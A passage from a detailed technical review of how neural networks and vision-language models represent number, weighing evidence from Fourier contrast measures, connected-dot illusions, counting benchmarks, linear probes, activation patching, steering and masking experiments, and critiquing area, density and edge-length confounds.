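
After one pass, the networks' choices matched total edge length better than number. After 200 passes, they matched number more closely than people's choices did. People were right 83% of the time on average, and 35 of the 40 showed a significant influence of "size", "spacing" or both.

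The weight for "spacing" was positive in people and in networks at both stages, so both tended to choose the more spread-out array. Relying on density alone would have produced the opposite bias. But multiplying density by area, with slightly too much weight on area, would also favor spread-out arrays, so the regression doesn't rule out that calculation.

The networks' small angle to number after 200 passes also depends partly on the classifier. It learned from correct answers on images in which "size" and "spacing" varied independently of number, so training favored ignoring them. To examine the networks without the classifier, Testolin and colleagues measured which images produced similar activity in the best-performing network, and which cue best predicted these similarities.

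After one pass, convex hull predicted them best, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.52 for edge length and 0.51 for number. After 200 passes, the correlations were 0.33 for both number and edge length and 0.30 for convex hull. Number had become easier to separate from the other cues, but edge length still described the network's overall activity as well as number did. Testolin and colleagues did not examine the convolutional networks in which other researchers had found number-selective units, so these results may not apply to those networks.

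### Contrast summed across spatial frequencies

One reason to expect an early visual system to carry a signal close to number is that it separates the image into patterns of different coarseness. A Fourier decomposition describes any image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own stripe width and orientation. A pattern's spatial frequency is its number of stripes per unit of distance, and its amplitude is its contribution to the image's contrast.

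In *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022) added up these contributions across orientations and frequencies and called the sum aggregate Fourier power. At a fixed contrast, it increased roughly as $N^{0.47}$, so doubling the number of dots raised it by about 39%. Dot size had almost no effect over a wide range, and spacing had only a small one.

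A rough calculation explains this. A dot of radius $r$ produces waves with amplitudes proportional to its area, $r^2$. Most of them lie below a frequency of about $1/r$, and the range of frequencies below that limit, counted in two dimensions, is proportional to $1/r^2$. The sum for one dot is therefore

$$r^2 \times \frac{1}{r^2} = 1$$

up to a constant, whatever the size of the dot. For $N$ scattered dots, the waves partly cancel, and sums of waves with random timing grow as $\sqrt{N}$, close to the measured 0.47. The result depends on adding amplitudes. Adding their squares, which is what "power" usually means, over all frequencies would give a total that follows dot area.

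It also depends on the cutoff that Park and Huber criticized, which changes with dot size. Paul and colleagues agree that the brain is unlikely to locate this cutoff, but argue that the sum up to it is proportional to the total over all frequencies. If the cutoff were the same high frequency for every image, larger dots would produce a larger sum.

They then scanned five people as they looked at displays of one to seven items, with occasional displays of twenty. The displays held total area, item size or total edge length constant, or packed the items closely together. Responses in early visual cortex increased with number, but only in the parts that process the location of the items. Aggregate Fourier power predicted these responses better than number or either of the two measures that Dakin and colleagues had proposed.

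In areas further along, including parts of the parietal and frontal lobes, responses peaked at particular numbers. Tuning to number predicted these responses better than tuning to Fourier power did, and the responses did not depend on which part of the visual field an area represents.

The differences in fit were small, because number and Fourier power rise together so closely that even good brain images can barely distinguish them. Fourier power explained about half a percentage point more of the variation in early visual cortex than number did, and number explained about one percentage point more in the later areas. Both differences were consistent across scans but not significant for the closely packed items.

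In *Distinct neural representational geometries of numerosity in early visual and association regions*, Karami, Castaldi and colleagues scanned 31 adults who looked at 6 to 29 dots. They measured how well number explained the similarity between patterns of brain activity after accounting for item area, total area, region area and density. Number still explained some of the similarity in most brain areas, starting with the first visual area, and explained more in parietal cortex and parts of the lower visual pathway. In the earliest areas, region area explained more than number did. The analysis did not include edge length or Fourier power, so either could account for number's contribution in the early areas.

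Paul and colleagues also found that published response curves for monotonic units in two networks, Stoianov and Zorzi's trained one and Kim and colleagues' untrained one, followed Fourier power more closely than the logarithm of number. But a simple quadratic curve fitted equally well, so the match mostly shows that the responses rise quickly and then flatten. A better test would use images in which Fourier power and number conflict. Changing shape or contrast could produce such images, since Paul and colleagues found that triangles have more Fourier power than circles, most stars have less than circles, and Fourier power rises in proportion to contrast.

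These findings give limited support to the density view. They suggest that the first visual signal related to number is a measure of contrast, which the brain can compute without separating objects. But this measure isn't density, because it hardly changes when the same dots are spread over a larger region. Paul and colleagues think later areas can compute number from it, and their results fit that account better than the idea that people perceive only texture.

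### Joining dots with lines

The connected-dots test, which Park and Huber also tried on their filter network, barely changes the image. If two dots with a radius of 10 pixels and a gap of 10 pixels between them are joined by a line 2 pixels wide, their total area increases by about 3% and their total edge length by about 13%, but two objects become one. Any system that estimates number from area or edge length should then give a slightly higher estimate.

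Burr, Anobile and Arrighi report that 20 dots look like about 15 when lines join them into ten pairs. The account of Dakin and colleagues predicts an increase instead, because joined dots have more fine detail. At moderate numbers, people even judged joined dots to be about 25% less dense. The lines reduced apparent number about half as much with 100 closely packed dots, as one would expect if people judge texture when they can't separate the items.

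Adding lines between dots changes other properties of an image, so good experiments also include the same lines without connecting the dots. For this comparison, Castaldi and colleagues (2021), in *The pupil responds spontaneously to perceived numerosity*, moved the lines to random positions. According to Burr, the pupil's response to black or white dots was stronger when there were more of them and weaker when lines joined them. Participants only had to look at the dots, so the effect does not depend on how people interpret a question about number.

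Paul and colleagues tested whether Fourier power could explain why joined dots look less numerous, and their comparisons suggest that it can't. Joined dots have less Fourier power than dots with separate lines, as the explanation predicts, but rotating the dots and lines to break the connection leaves Fourier power equally low, and people see more items again. Joined dots also have more Fourier power than dots without any lines, although they look less numerous. In electrical recordings that Paul and colleagues cite, the connections affect a later response to number but not an early one.

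Joined pairs might also stand out and draw attention away from other items. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* considers this explanation but attributes the effect to grouping.

The illusion is strong evidence that people take account of separate objects when judging sparse displays. It doesn't show that they tally the objects, since a tally would have given 10 rather than 15. It also doesn't rule out every density account. In Negen's version, the visual system first separates the objects, then estimates how densely they are packed and multiplies by area, so joining dots into pairs lowers that density too.

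For networks, the test is most useful against explanations based on edges or contrast. Park and Huber's filter network doesn't identify objects, yet its response falls by 6%, so a small drop isn't enough to show that a system identifies objects. The filter network is also a poor guide to deep networks trained on photographs, because it has only a single layer of fixed filters.

Nasr and colleagues' three image sets contain only separate items. To test a unit that prefers 8, an experimenter could show it 16 dots joined by lines into eight pairs, and then the same dots and lines with the connections broken. If the unit responds to the number of separate objects, it should respond strongly to the first image and weakly to the second. If it responds to edge length or summed contrast, it should respond similarly to both.

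## Counting behavior and linear probes in vision-language models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained a classifier to read number from a network's activity, so the network never had to produce a number itself. A vision-language model that is shown seven objects and asked how many there are has to answer "seven". If it answers "six", it may have lost the number while processing the image, or it may have represented seven but failed to turn that into the right word. A correct answer doesn't show that the model counted, because a good estimate of a small set is often exactly right.

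CLIP (2021) can't write an answer, so researchers test its counting by comparing its scores for captions such as "three dogs" and "four dogs". Paiss and colleagues (2023), cited in *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI* (Testolin, Hou and Zorzi, 2025), improved CLIP's counting of up to ten objects by training it further with a penalty for matching an image to a caption that gives the wrong number. Ordinary captions are poor training data for counting. Testolin and colleagues searched two large collections of training captions and found that large numbers were far rarer than small ones and that some captions gave a number that didn't match the picture.

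### NumerosityVLM

Fu, Li and colleagues (*NumerosityVLM*, 2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 computer-generated images with a white background. The set has 50 images for each combination of six conditions, three categories (apples, butterflies and human figures) and twelve numbers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 and 100).

Accuracy ranged from 15.6% for InternVL3-1B to 84.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. CLIP scored 20.4% and LLaVA-1.5 27.2%, while the other three models scored between 71% and 78%. The table shows the average for the four stronger and the three weaker models in each condition.

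| Condition | Stronger models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: items of equal size at random positions | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Total area fixed | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Convex hull fixed | 77.7% | 20.9% |
| Plain silhouettes instead of detailed pictures | 72.1% | 18.2% |
| Colored dots | 77.7% | 17.2% |
| Gray dots | 80.9% | 17.8% |

The stronger models did best with gray dots, so they don't need recognizable objects to judge number. By contrast, the code that Wu, Ge and colleagues found in AlexNet's output layer failed when patches of noise replaced the objects.

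The models chose from a list of answers, apparently the twelve numbers themselves, since guessing would have scored 8.34%. Fu and colleagues also asked for free-form answers but don't report scores for them, because some responses were cut off before a number appeared.

The stronger models were right 95% of the time for 1 to 4 items, 86% for 5 to 18 and 52% for 29 to 100. These scores don't require counting, because from 5 upward each answer on the list is 35% to 64% larger than the one before. A person whose estimates have a standard deviation of 15% of the number, which is typical for adults, and who picks the nearest answer on a logarithmic scale would be right about 80% of the time for 5 to 18 items and 85% for 29 to 100. The models did slightly better than such a person on medium sets and much worse on large ones.

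All seven models tended to undercount when shown more than 50 items. If 100 was the largest answer on the list, that limit explains part of the undercounting, because a model shown 100 items could only err by answering too low.

Fu and colleagues conclude that model architecture explains far more of the variation in accuracy than the images do. Partial $\omega^2$, which estimates the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, was 0.325 for the model, 0.005 for the condition and 0.001 for the category. But "architecture" is too specific, because the models also differ in size, training data and image resolution. InternVL3-1B and InternVL3-8B belong to the same family and use the same type of vision encoder, but the 8B model has a much larger language model. They scored 16% and 77%, respectively.

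### What the fixed hull and the fixed area show

Fixing the convex hull makes density rise faster with the number of items, yet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both groups of models. This is some evidence that the models do not simply infer number from density. Five random points span about 22% of the available area on average, and a hundred span about 88%, so the number of items per unit of spanned area rises about fivefold between 5 and 100 items in the baseline images. With a fixed hull, it rises about twentyfold. A model that converted this density into a number by one fixed rule would miscount on at least one of the two image sets.

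However, a model that multiplied density by area would get both sets right. Density also rises with number in all six conditions, so the two never conflict. A conflict would require images in which density falls as number rises, such as 5 apples crowded into a corner and 11 scattered over the whole canvas.

The stronger models do well when total area is fixed, so they don't rely on total area alone. The improvement over the baseline is harder to interpret because the items are also larger. Each item covers 2,500 pixels in the baseline images, while the items in a fixed-area image share 250,000 pixels. With four items, each is 25 times as large as in the baseline, and items shrink to the baseline size only when there are 100.

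The 12-point gain among the weaker models could come entirely from larger items being easier to see. CLIP reduces every image to 224 pixels across, so a baseline item is about 11 pixels wide, while each of four fixed-area items is about 55 pixels wide.

### Layer-by-layer probes

To find where the weaker models lose information about number, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer, from the first processing of the image to the last layer of the language model. The vision encoder divides an image into small square patches and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). In one version of the test, the probe received the average of all the patch vectors, and in another it received a single vector that summarizes the image.

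The probes could decode number from the averaged patches in the earliest layers. By the end of the vision encoder, they could decode it well in both stronger and weaker models. In the language model, the stronger models kept the information up to the output, but the weaker ones lost much of it. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how they turn a visual representation into an answer. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also examines whether counting breaks down when models recognize the objects, represent their number or put it into words.

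The probes used only the images of colored dots, in which every dot has the same area. Total area is therefore proportional to number, and averaging the patches preserves it almost perfectly. As a simplification, let a blank patch produce the vector $b$, and let a dot that covers a fraction $a_j$ of patch $j$ add $a_j v$. With $P$ patches, $N$ dots of 2,500 pixels and an image 1,024 pixels wide, the average is

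$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_j (b + a_j v) = b + \frac{2500\,N}{1024^2}\,v \approx b + 0.0024\,N\,v$$

The average over patches moves along a straight line as dots are added, even before the model combines information from different patches. A probe can learn which point on the line corresponds to which number. When a probe decodes number from the early layers of these models, it may therefore be measuring only the total area of the dots.

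Fu and colleagues do not list the possible confound with area among their limitations. They checked that the results didn't depend on the probe's settings, and they acknowledge that probes provide correlational rather than causal evidence. Neither point addresses the confound, because a well-tuned probe can still decode area instead of number.

A good test would be to train the probe on these dots and then apply it, without retraining, to dots with a fixed total area. Fu and colleagues' fixed-area images are nearly suitable, but they show apples, butterflies and people, so the probe could also fail because the objects look different. For plain dots with the same total area of 250,000 pixels, the possible explanations predict very different answers.

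| Actual number of dots | Probe reads area | Probe reads edge length | Probe reads number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 29 | 100 | 54 | 29 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A probe that reads area would output 100 every time, because 100 of the original dots cover 250,000 pixels. The test would not separate number from density unless the images also varied the size of the region containing the dots.

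### How much a probe can read from the input alone

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Counting Circuits*. They argue that on simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy even before the model processes the input. They make this argument against earlier work that used probes to attribute models' counting errors to the last layer.

Their own dot images show why the objection is plausible. Each image is a grid of 144 squares, and one to ten of them contain a black dot with a radius of 4 pixels. Each dot has about 50 dark pixels, so dividing the total number of dark pixels by 50 always gives the correct number of dots. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the correct number for only 76% of these images.

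Such a gap could mean that the model encodes the number but can't output it. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this conclusion from probes of four models in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They used images of one to nine objects of a fixed size and probed the vector at the last position of the text prompt. Most types of probe identified the true number with an F1 score above 0.8, and scores were near-perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes for the true number performed best in earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer did.

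Probing the last text position gives better evidence than probing an average over patches, because that position contains no image information until the model moves it there. El-Shangiti and colleagues also found that simple probes did about as well as a small neural network, which suggests that the probes weren't doing the counting. But a simple probe can decode area as easily as number.

The probe also has an advantage over the model because it learns during training how much area corresponds to one object in that particular set of images. The model has to answer questions about any image, so it can't rely on a fixed object size. A successful probe may therefore be converting the model's representation of area into a count, using a conversion that only the experimenter's labels provide. Mixing shapes, as some of El-Shangiti and colleagues' image sets do, weakens the link between area and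 number but doesn't remove it.

Two controls would answer most of Che and colleagues' objection. Researchers should train the same probe on the raw pixels and on an untrained copy of the model, and credit the trained model only with accuracy beyond these baselines. They should also vary item size, total area and spacing separately, and test the probe on combinations that conflict with those in its training data.

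As a different control, Che and colleagues averaged only the vectors of patches that contain objects. For identical dots, this average is initially $b + v$ whether there are two dots or ten, so it no longer reveals total area. Accuracy started low, then rose sharply between layers 15 and 23 of the language model. Information related to number therefore reaches the object patches during processing. That information could still be total area, gathered from the rest of the image, so this control works best together with images in which area and number conflict.

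### Subitizing and Weber's law

To compare models with people, Testolin and colleagues showed the models one to ten apples, people, butterflies, dots or clip-art pictures. They classified each model by a standard used for children, in which a "four-knower" gives the right answer at least 67% of the time for each number up to four, and gives each of those numbers less than half the time when a different number is correct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 89% of the time, GPT-4V 74% and Gemini Pro 60%, but all three were only four-knowers. Older models such as BLIP-2 made mistakes even with one or two objects and favored particular answers, such as 4 and 6.

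Accuracy up to four looks like subitizing, but it could have other causes. Small numbers are the most common in captions, so the models were trained on them the most. Small numbers are also proportionally further apart, as with Zhang and Wu's Nu-Net.

Testolin and colleagues then compared each model's pattern of answers with that of an ideal human who makes no errors up to four and follows Weber's law above that, with a Weber fraction of 0.15. Correlations for the best models ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. These correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because a system that counted perfectly would also correlate at roughly 0.8 with the ideal human, since both usually give answers at or near the correct number. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was much more accurate than Gemini Pro but had a lower correlation.

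An earlier version of the study, *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI* (2024), tested Weber's law more directly by fitting

$$\log SE = \alpha + \beta\log\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average answer to a given number and $SE$ measures the spread of the answers. Weber's law predicts $\beta = 1$, so that the spread doubles when the number does. For GPT-4V, $\beta$ was 0.98 for people and 1.07 for butterflies, but 0.73 for dots, significantly below 1. For Gemini, the line fitted poorly in almost every category. The fits that agree with Weber's law are weak support for it, since the largest number was 10 and the analysis left out small numbers on which a model made no errors. A slope can easily fail to differ from 1 with so few points.

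Over wider ranges, the results depart more clearly from Weber's law, which predicts a constant relative error. In Fu and colleagues' stronger models, the relative error rose from 4% for 5 to 18 items to 17% for 29 to 100. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, found the same tendency with up to 50 objects. Most of their models had a relative error below 10% for fewer than ten objects, but it grew quickly beyond 30. Textured objects and backgrounds increased the error. This pattern could arise if a model tries to pick out each item and misses more of them in crowded images, or if it has seen few images labeled with large numbers.

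Other errors look even less human. In *CountVideoBench*, a test of sixteen models on videos of static objects, Chapus and Crispim-Junior (2026) report that each model's accuracy peaked at its own set of numbers and fell sharply at neighboring numbers, whereas human estimates get worse gradually.

Even when a model follows Weber's law, the cause may be its language model. Fu and colleagues gave each language model sentences such as "The number is 7" for every number from 1 to 100, with no image. In the four stronger models, the main direction of variation in the responses was close to a logarithmic scale ($R^2 = 0.95$, against 0.73 for a linear one). A model could therefore confuse large numbers more easily than small ones because of how it represents number words.

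### Exact counting in late 2026

When images are simple, the strongest recent models can count exactly rather than only estimate. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in October 2026 on black dots and photographs. For dots, they measured the largest number up to which a model gave the exact answer at least 80% of the time, after smoothing its accuracy curve.

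| Model | Dots: exact up to | Photos, 2–10 objects | Photos, 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 59% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |

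Some of the dot limits are uncertain. Jia and colleagues used only six images for each number above 60, and the interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro runs from 50 to 200. Even so, estimation can't plausibly explain a limit near 150. To be exactly right 80% of the time at 150 dots, an estimator would need errors with a standard deviation of about 0.4 dots, or 0.26%, compared with about 15% for people.

The models don't count in one step. Gemini 3.7 Flash generated a median of 480 tokens (short pieces of text) of hidden reasoning before each answer, and 3,146 for 150 dots. When Jia and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning in GPT-5 mini, its counting limit fell from 7 dots to 2.

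They also asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to write out its reasoning for arrays of 80 or more dots. In 6 of 30 replies, it tallied the dots row by row, and all six answers were exact. In the other 24, it divided the image into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates. Only 8 of those answers were exact.

Jia and colleagues made the counting visible by letting the models place numbered tags on the objects. Tagging rarely improved accuracy, but it let the researchers check whether a model had tagged each object once. Gemini 3.7 Flash missed 14.5 of every 100 objects and tagged only 1.3 twice. When the researchers secretly removed a correct tag, the model tagged the object again in 84% of runs. This behavior is close to counting in the strict sense, but it doesn't show what the model does when it answers without tags. In the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the number of tags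 matched a model's direct answer in only 10% to 53% of images, depending on the model.

The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) is more positive about this approach, reporting that vision-language models often match or beat specialized counting programs when prompted to locate the objects first. Locating them may mainly prevent very large mistakes. On another set of photographs, *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports an average error of 4.4 objects for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave only a number, and 7.3 for the best image generator, which marked the objects before counting. But the image generator had the lower error on a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily (15.5 against 23.7).

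Counting objects in a photograph, unlike counting black spots on a white background, requires a model to first work out what counts as one object. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) made this step especially demanding by choosing 546 photographs with mirrors or glass. One shows five cats, but only four are real because one also appears in a mirror. Lu and colleagues asked 40 models and five people to count both the visible appearances, including reflections, and the physical objects. For visible appearances, where the correct answer averages about 11, people were off by 0.04 on average, Gemini 3.7 Flash by 2.7 and GPT-6 Astra by 3.0. For physical objects, the errors were 0.02, 2.0 and 2.7. People answered every question about a given type of object correctly in 96% of cases, compared with 13% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the models, and 3% for GPT-6 Astra.

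## Interventions on count representations in vision-language models

A probe can read a number from a model's activity even if the model never uses that information. Fu and colleagues therefore plan to follow their probes with causal interventions, in which they change the activity inside a model and check whether its answer changes.

Interventions can also help show whether a model tallies separate objects or uses a magnitude code. A magnitude code represents an overall amount, such as total area or the share of the image that objects cover, which the model converts into a number.

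### Copying activity from one image to another

The language model processes image patches and pieces of the prompt's text as one sequence of tokens, each with its own vector. In each layer, components called attention heads update each token's vector with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. Information about the image can reach the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, only through these heads.

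Activation patching tests which tokens supply that information. Suppose a model answers "three" for an image of three dots and "five" for an image of five. A researcher runs the model on the five-dot image and saves the vectors of all the image tokens at layer 10. The researcher then runs it on the three-dot image, replaces the image-token vectors at layer 10 with the saved ones, and runs the remaining layers as usual. If the answer changes to "five", the later layers take the number from the image tokens. If it stays "three", the later layers don't rely on those tokens, perhaps because the information has already moved to the text tokens.

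If copying vectors from a five-dot image into the model's run on a three-dot image changes its answer to "five", that doesn't show what the vectors represent. Swapping every image token before the first layer amounts to showing the model the five-dot image, so the answer will change regardless of how the model encodes number. If the five dots also cover more area than the three, the swap copies the larger area along with the larger number.

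In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image classifier to count one to ten black shapes and showed that patching and probing can give different results. In the final layers, a probe could read the number from a single object's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token into another image had no effect on the classifier's answer. In the middle layers, where the probe did much worse, copying a token could change the answer.

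In the middle layers, copying a square's token from an image of a square and a rectangle into an image of the square alone changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although the square looked the same in both. The token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the first image. That information was incomplete, however. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's token from an image of three shapes into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3.

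The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. A combination of area and edge length can explain the classifier's perfect accuracy on new images, though total area alone can't, because three squares cover as much as one rectangle. If a patch has sides of length 1, half the perimeter minus the area is $2 - 1 = 1$ for a square and $4 - 3 = 1$ for a rectangle. Adding this up over the image gives the correct number, as long as the shapes don't touch, without separating one shape from another. The experiment therefore doesn't favor a tally over a magnitude code.

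### The path from image to answer

Che and colleagues used patching to trace count information through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose language model has 28 layers. They made 100 pairs of dot images that differed in the number of dots but otherwise had the same layout, and copied activity from the model's run on one image into its run on the other. In the first 15 or so layers, copying the activity of the image tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 onward this effect dropped sharply, while copying the activity of the last prompt token became more effective, with a peak at layer 23. The count information apparently moves from the image tokens to the text tokens between layers 15 and 22. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift.

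Che and colleagues then patched each of the model's 784 attention heads separately and found that 43 (5.5%) mattered for the answer by their criterion. Some of these, mostly in layers 16 to 24, take much of their input from the image. The three with the largest effect are in layer 26, close to the model's output, and take most of their input from the text. When Che and colleagues translated the output of individual heads into words, the top word for one of these three was the correct number 77% of the time.

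The image pairs vary other properties along with number. Every dot in this image set has a radius of 4 pixels, so going from three to five dots increases total area from about 151 to 251 pixels and total edge length from about 75 to 126 pixels. The number of dots per unit of image area also rises by two-thirds. The 43 heads could therefore belong to a circuit that counts dots or to one that measures any of these quantities and converts the result into a number word.

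The same experiment would be more informative if the three dots were larger than the five. Three dots with a radius of 7 pixels have more total area and a longer total edge than five dots with a radius of 4 pixels. If copying a head's output from the five-dot image still pushed the answer from "three" toward "five", that head could not be carrying area or edge length. Ruling out density too would require spreading the five dots over a wide region and crowding the three into a small one.

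Che and colleagues also tried to strengthen the circuit by training the model on 8,000 simple images of dots and polygons. They encouraged attention to the objects, then sharpened the attention of the heads they had identified. The table shows accuracy on photorealistic generated images (SynReal) and real photographs (PixMo-Count).

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SynReal | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5% | 58.8% |
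| Ordinary training on the simple images | 79.8% | 61.7% |
| With attention directed to the objects | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| With the identified heads sharpened as well | 84.8% | 64.2% |

More than half of each improvement came from ordinary training, which doesn't depend on knowing which heads matter. The transfer to photographs is weak evidence against a code for total area. A model that had learned to divide dark area by the size of a dot would do badly on photographs, where one dog can cover thousands of pixels. Training on 1 to 10 dots also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30. Better attention to objects could help either kind of code, so Che and colleagues' results as a whole favor neither.

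### Steering a model toward the correct number

Besides their probes, El-Shangiti and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that models often represent the correct number but misread it when they answer.

The first compares probes trained to predict the true number with probes trained to predict the model's answer. For two of the four types of probe, the two weight vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model bases its answer on a different part of its activity from the part that best reflects the true number. But two probes can also learn different weights for the same information, especially when each vector has thousands of entries. Comparing two probes trained separately on the same labels would show how much of the difference this explains.

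The second is a steering experiment on InternVL2-1B, a small model that was right for only about a quarter of the images. For each image, El-Shangiti and colleagues added a vector to the activity at the last prompt token:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_y - w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

Here $x$ is the original activity, $\text{RMS}(x)$ is its typical size, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The vector $w_y$ is the probe's direction for the true number, and $w_{\hat y}$ is its direction for the number the model gave. If the model answers "six" for seven objects, the push moves the activity away from six and toward seven. On images with varied colors and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46%. On two of the other three image sets, it rose by 6 to 8 points. Pushes in random directions did not help, and strong ones lowered accuracy.

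The experiment shows that these directions influence the answer, but the researchers supplied the correct number, so it doesn't show that the model had it. A model with no information about the number of objects could still have one direction that leads to the word "six" and another that leads to "seven". Pushing it from six toward seven whenever seven is correct would improve its accuracy in the same way. The random directions aren't a fair comparison, since they contain no information about the correct answer.

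The researchers could avoid this problem by steering toward the number the probe predicts for each new image. Any improvement would then have to come from information already in the model's activity. This still would not identify the code, because the objects had a fixed size and the probe may have been detecting their total area. The steering test therefore supports neither a tally nor a magnitude code.

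El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained detectors to predict when a model's answer was wrong. Asking the model to reconsider only the answers flagged as wrong raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. But they suspect that detectors trained on the vision encoder mainly recognize crowded images, on which the models make more mistakes. If so, a detector can predict errors without any information about the exact number.

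### Hiding stones on a Go board

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues changed one object at a time to see what each one contributed to the answer. They used a small model that they had trained to count the black stones on Go boards and ignore the white ones. A board has 361 points, and each stone exactly filled one image token.

The model first learned to count up to 99 letters in strings of text, then up to 49 stones. It counted correctly on every new board with up to 49 stones but failed on every board with 50 or more, where it often answered 49, 5 or 6, or gave no number. It still counted up to 99 letters perfectly, so it could write the larger numbers.

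Pang and colleagues then tested whether the model could match quantities it couldn't name. They gave it a board and a string of text, and it judged whether the board had as many black stones as the text had letters of a certain kind. It was right more than 70% of the time with 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing, although it had been trained on this task with no more than 49. Accuracy declined as the numbers grew and fell to chance above 99.

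To find out what the vision encoder represents, they trained a probe to decide whether a single image token shows a black stone, then summed its decisions over all 361 tokens. This sum, which they call the "hidden number", was correct for up to 120 stones, although the probe's training boards had at most 49.

However, the researchers calculated the hidden number by adding up the probe's results for individual stones. The number therefore shows that the model encodes each stone separately, but it is not a total stored in the model. The probe's success on fuller boards is unsurprising, because recognizing one black stone doesn't require knowing how many others there are. Pang and colleagues used the same method on each layer of the language model and concluded that the exact number is present throughout, but their results also show only that information about individual stones survives.

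The masking experiment comes closer to testing for a tally. Pang and colleagues took boards the model had counted correctly, hid the tokens of $k$ black stones from the attention heads, and checked whether the answer fell by exactly $k$. It did so almost always with one to three stones hidden, slightly less often with four, and about 75% of the time with five.

They take this as evidence that the model counts the stones rather than relying on overall image statistics. But because every stone is the same size, the answer would fall by one for each hidden stone whether the model counted stones or measured black area. The white stones prevent the model from using the total area of all stones, but not the area of the black ones.

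The model could also be using the share of the board that is black. Attention heads compute weighted averages, so a head that attends equally to every point can measure this share directly. Multiplying it by 361 gives the number of stones. If the researchers hide $k$ of $N$ black stones, $N-k$ remain among $361-k$ visible points, and the model's estimate becomes

$$361 \times \frac{N-k}{361-k}$$

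With 49 stones and five hidden, this gives 44.6, which rounds to 45 instead of 44. The error is too small to matter when fewer stones are hidden or the board has fewer stones. The table compares the two predictions with the reported results, assuming every number of stones from $k$ to 49 is equally common. The predictions come from a simplified calculation that Pang and colleagues did not make.

| Stones hidden | Predicted by a tally | Predicted from the black share | Reported |
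|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | slightly lower |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 73–77% |

Pang and colleagues attribute the drop at five to a shift in how attention is distributed, and the calculation shows how such a shift could produce it. The match is only suggestive, since hiding several tokens might also disturb a tally. Hiding empty points would distinguish the two explanations. If the board had 40 black stones and 20 empty points were hidden, a tally would still give 40, while a model that relied on the share of visible points holding black stones would give about 42.

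A code for the black share could also explain the matching results. The strings in the letter-counting task had 361 characters, as many as the board has points. If the matching task's strings were as long, 75 letters made up the same share of the string as 75 stones did of the board, and the model could have compared the two shares. The experiments are good evidence that the model encodes separate stones, but they fit a magnitude code at least as well as a tally.

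Pang and colleagues also found that counting stones and counting letters relied on different attention heads in about 74% of cases. They infer that the model has separate codes for visual and written quantities. But the language part of the model has only four heads, so if each task relied on a single head chosen at random, the two heads would differ 75% of the time.

Pang and colleagues checked their main results on Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model, using boards with 36 points and up to 20 black stones. The model's accuracy fell steeply above five stones and was close to zero by 15, which roughly agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding that the same model can count up to about 7 dots exactly. The sum of the probe's outputs for individual tokens was off by less than 0.1 on average, while the model's own answers were widely scattered around the correct number, as expected from estimation.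 Pang and colleagues don't report hiding stones from this model, so the check confirms that a large model encodes separate stones but not that each stone changes its answer by one.

### Marking an object as relevant

Hiding a stone changes how much black is visible to the model. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, 2026) changed a model's count without adding or removing anything visible.

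Song and colleagues put the question before the image so that information from the question could reach the image tokens. If the question asks how many shapes are red, a probe can classify a red shape as relevant from its tokens. With neutral text before the image, the probe performs at chance. They computed the average difference between an object's activity when it was relevant to the question and when it was not. This difference serves as a relevance marker that they could add to or subtract from any object's activity.

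In one example, the model's input was an image with one green shape and a question about how many green shapes there were. Adding the mark to a blue cross changed the answer from 1 to 2. Subtracting it from the green shape should change the answer to 0. These interventions succeeded in about 60% of cases, more often than random changes of the same size. Marks taken from yes-or-no questions also worked for counting, so the mark seems to indicate relevance in general.

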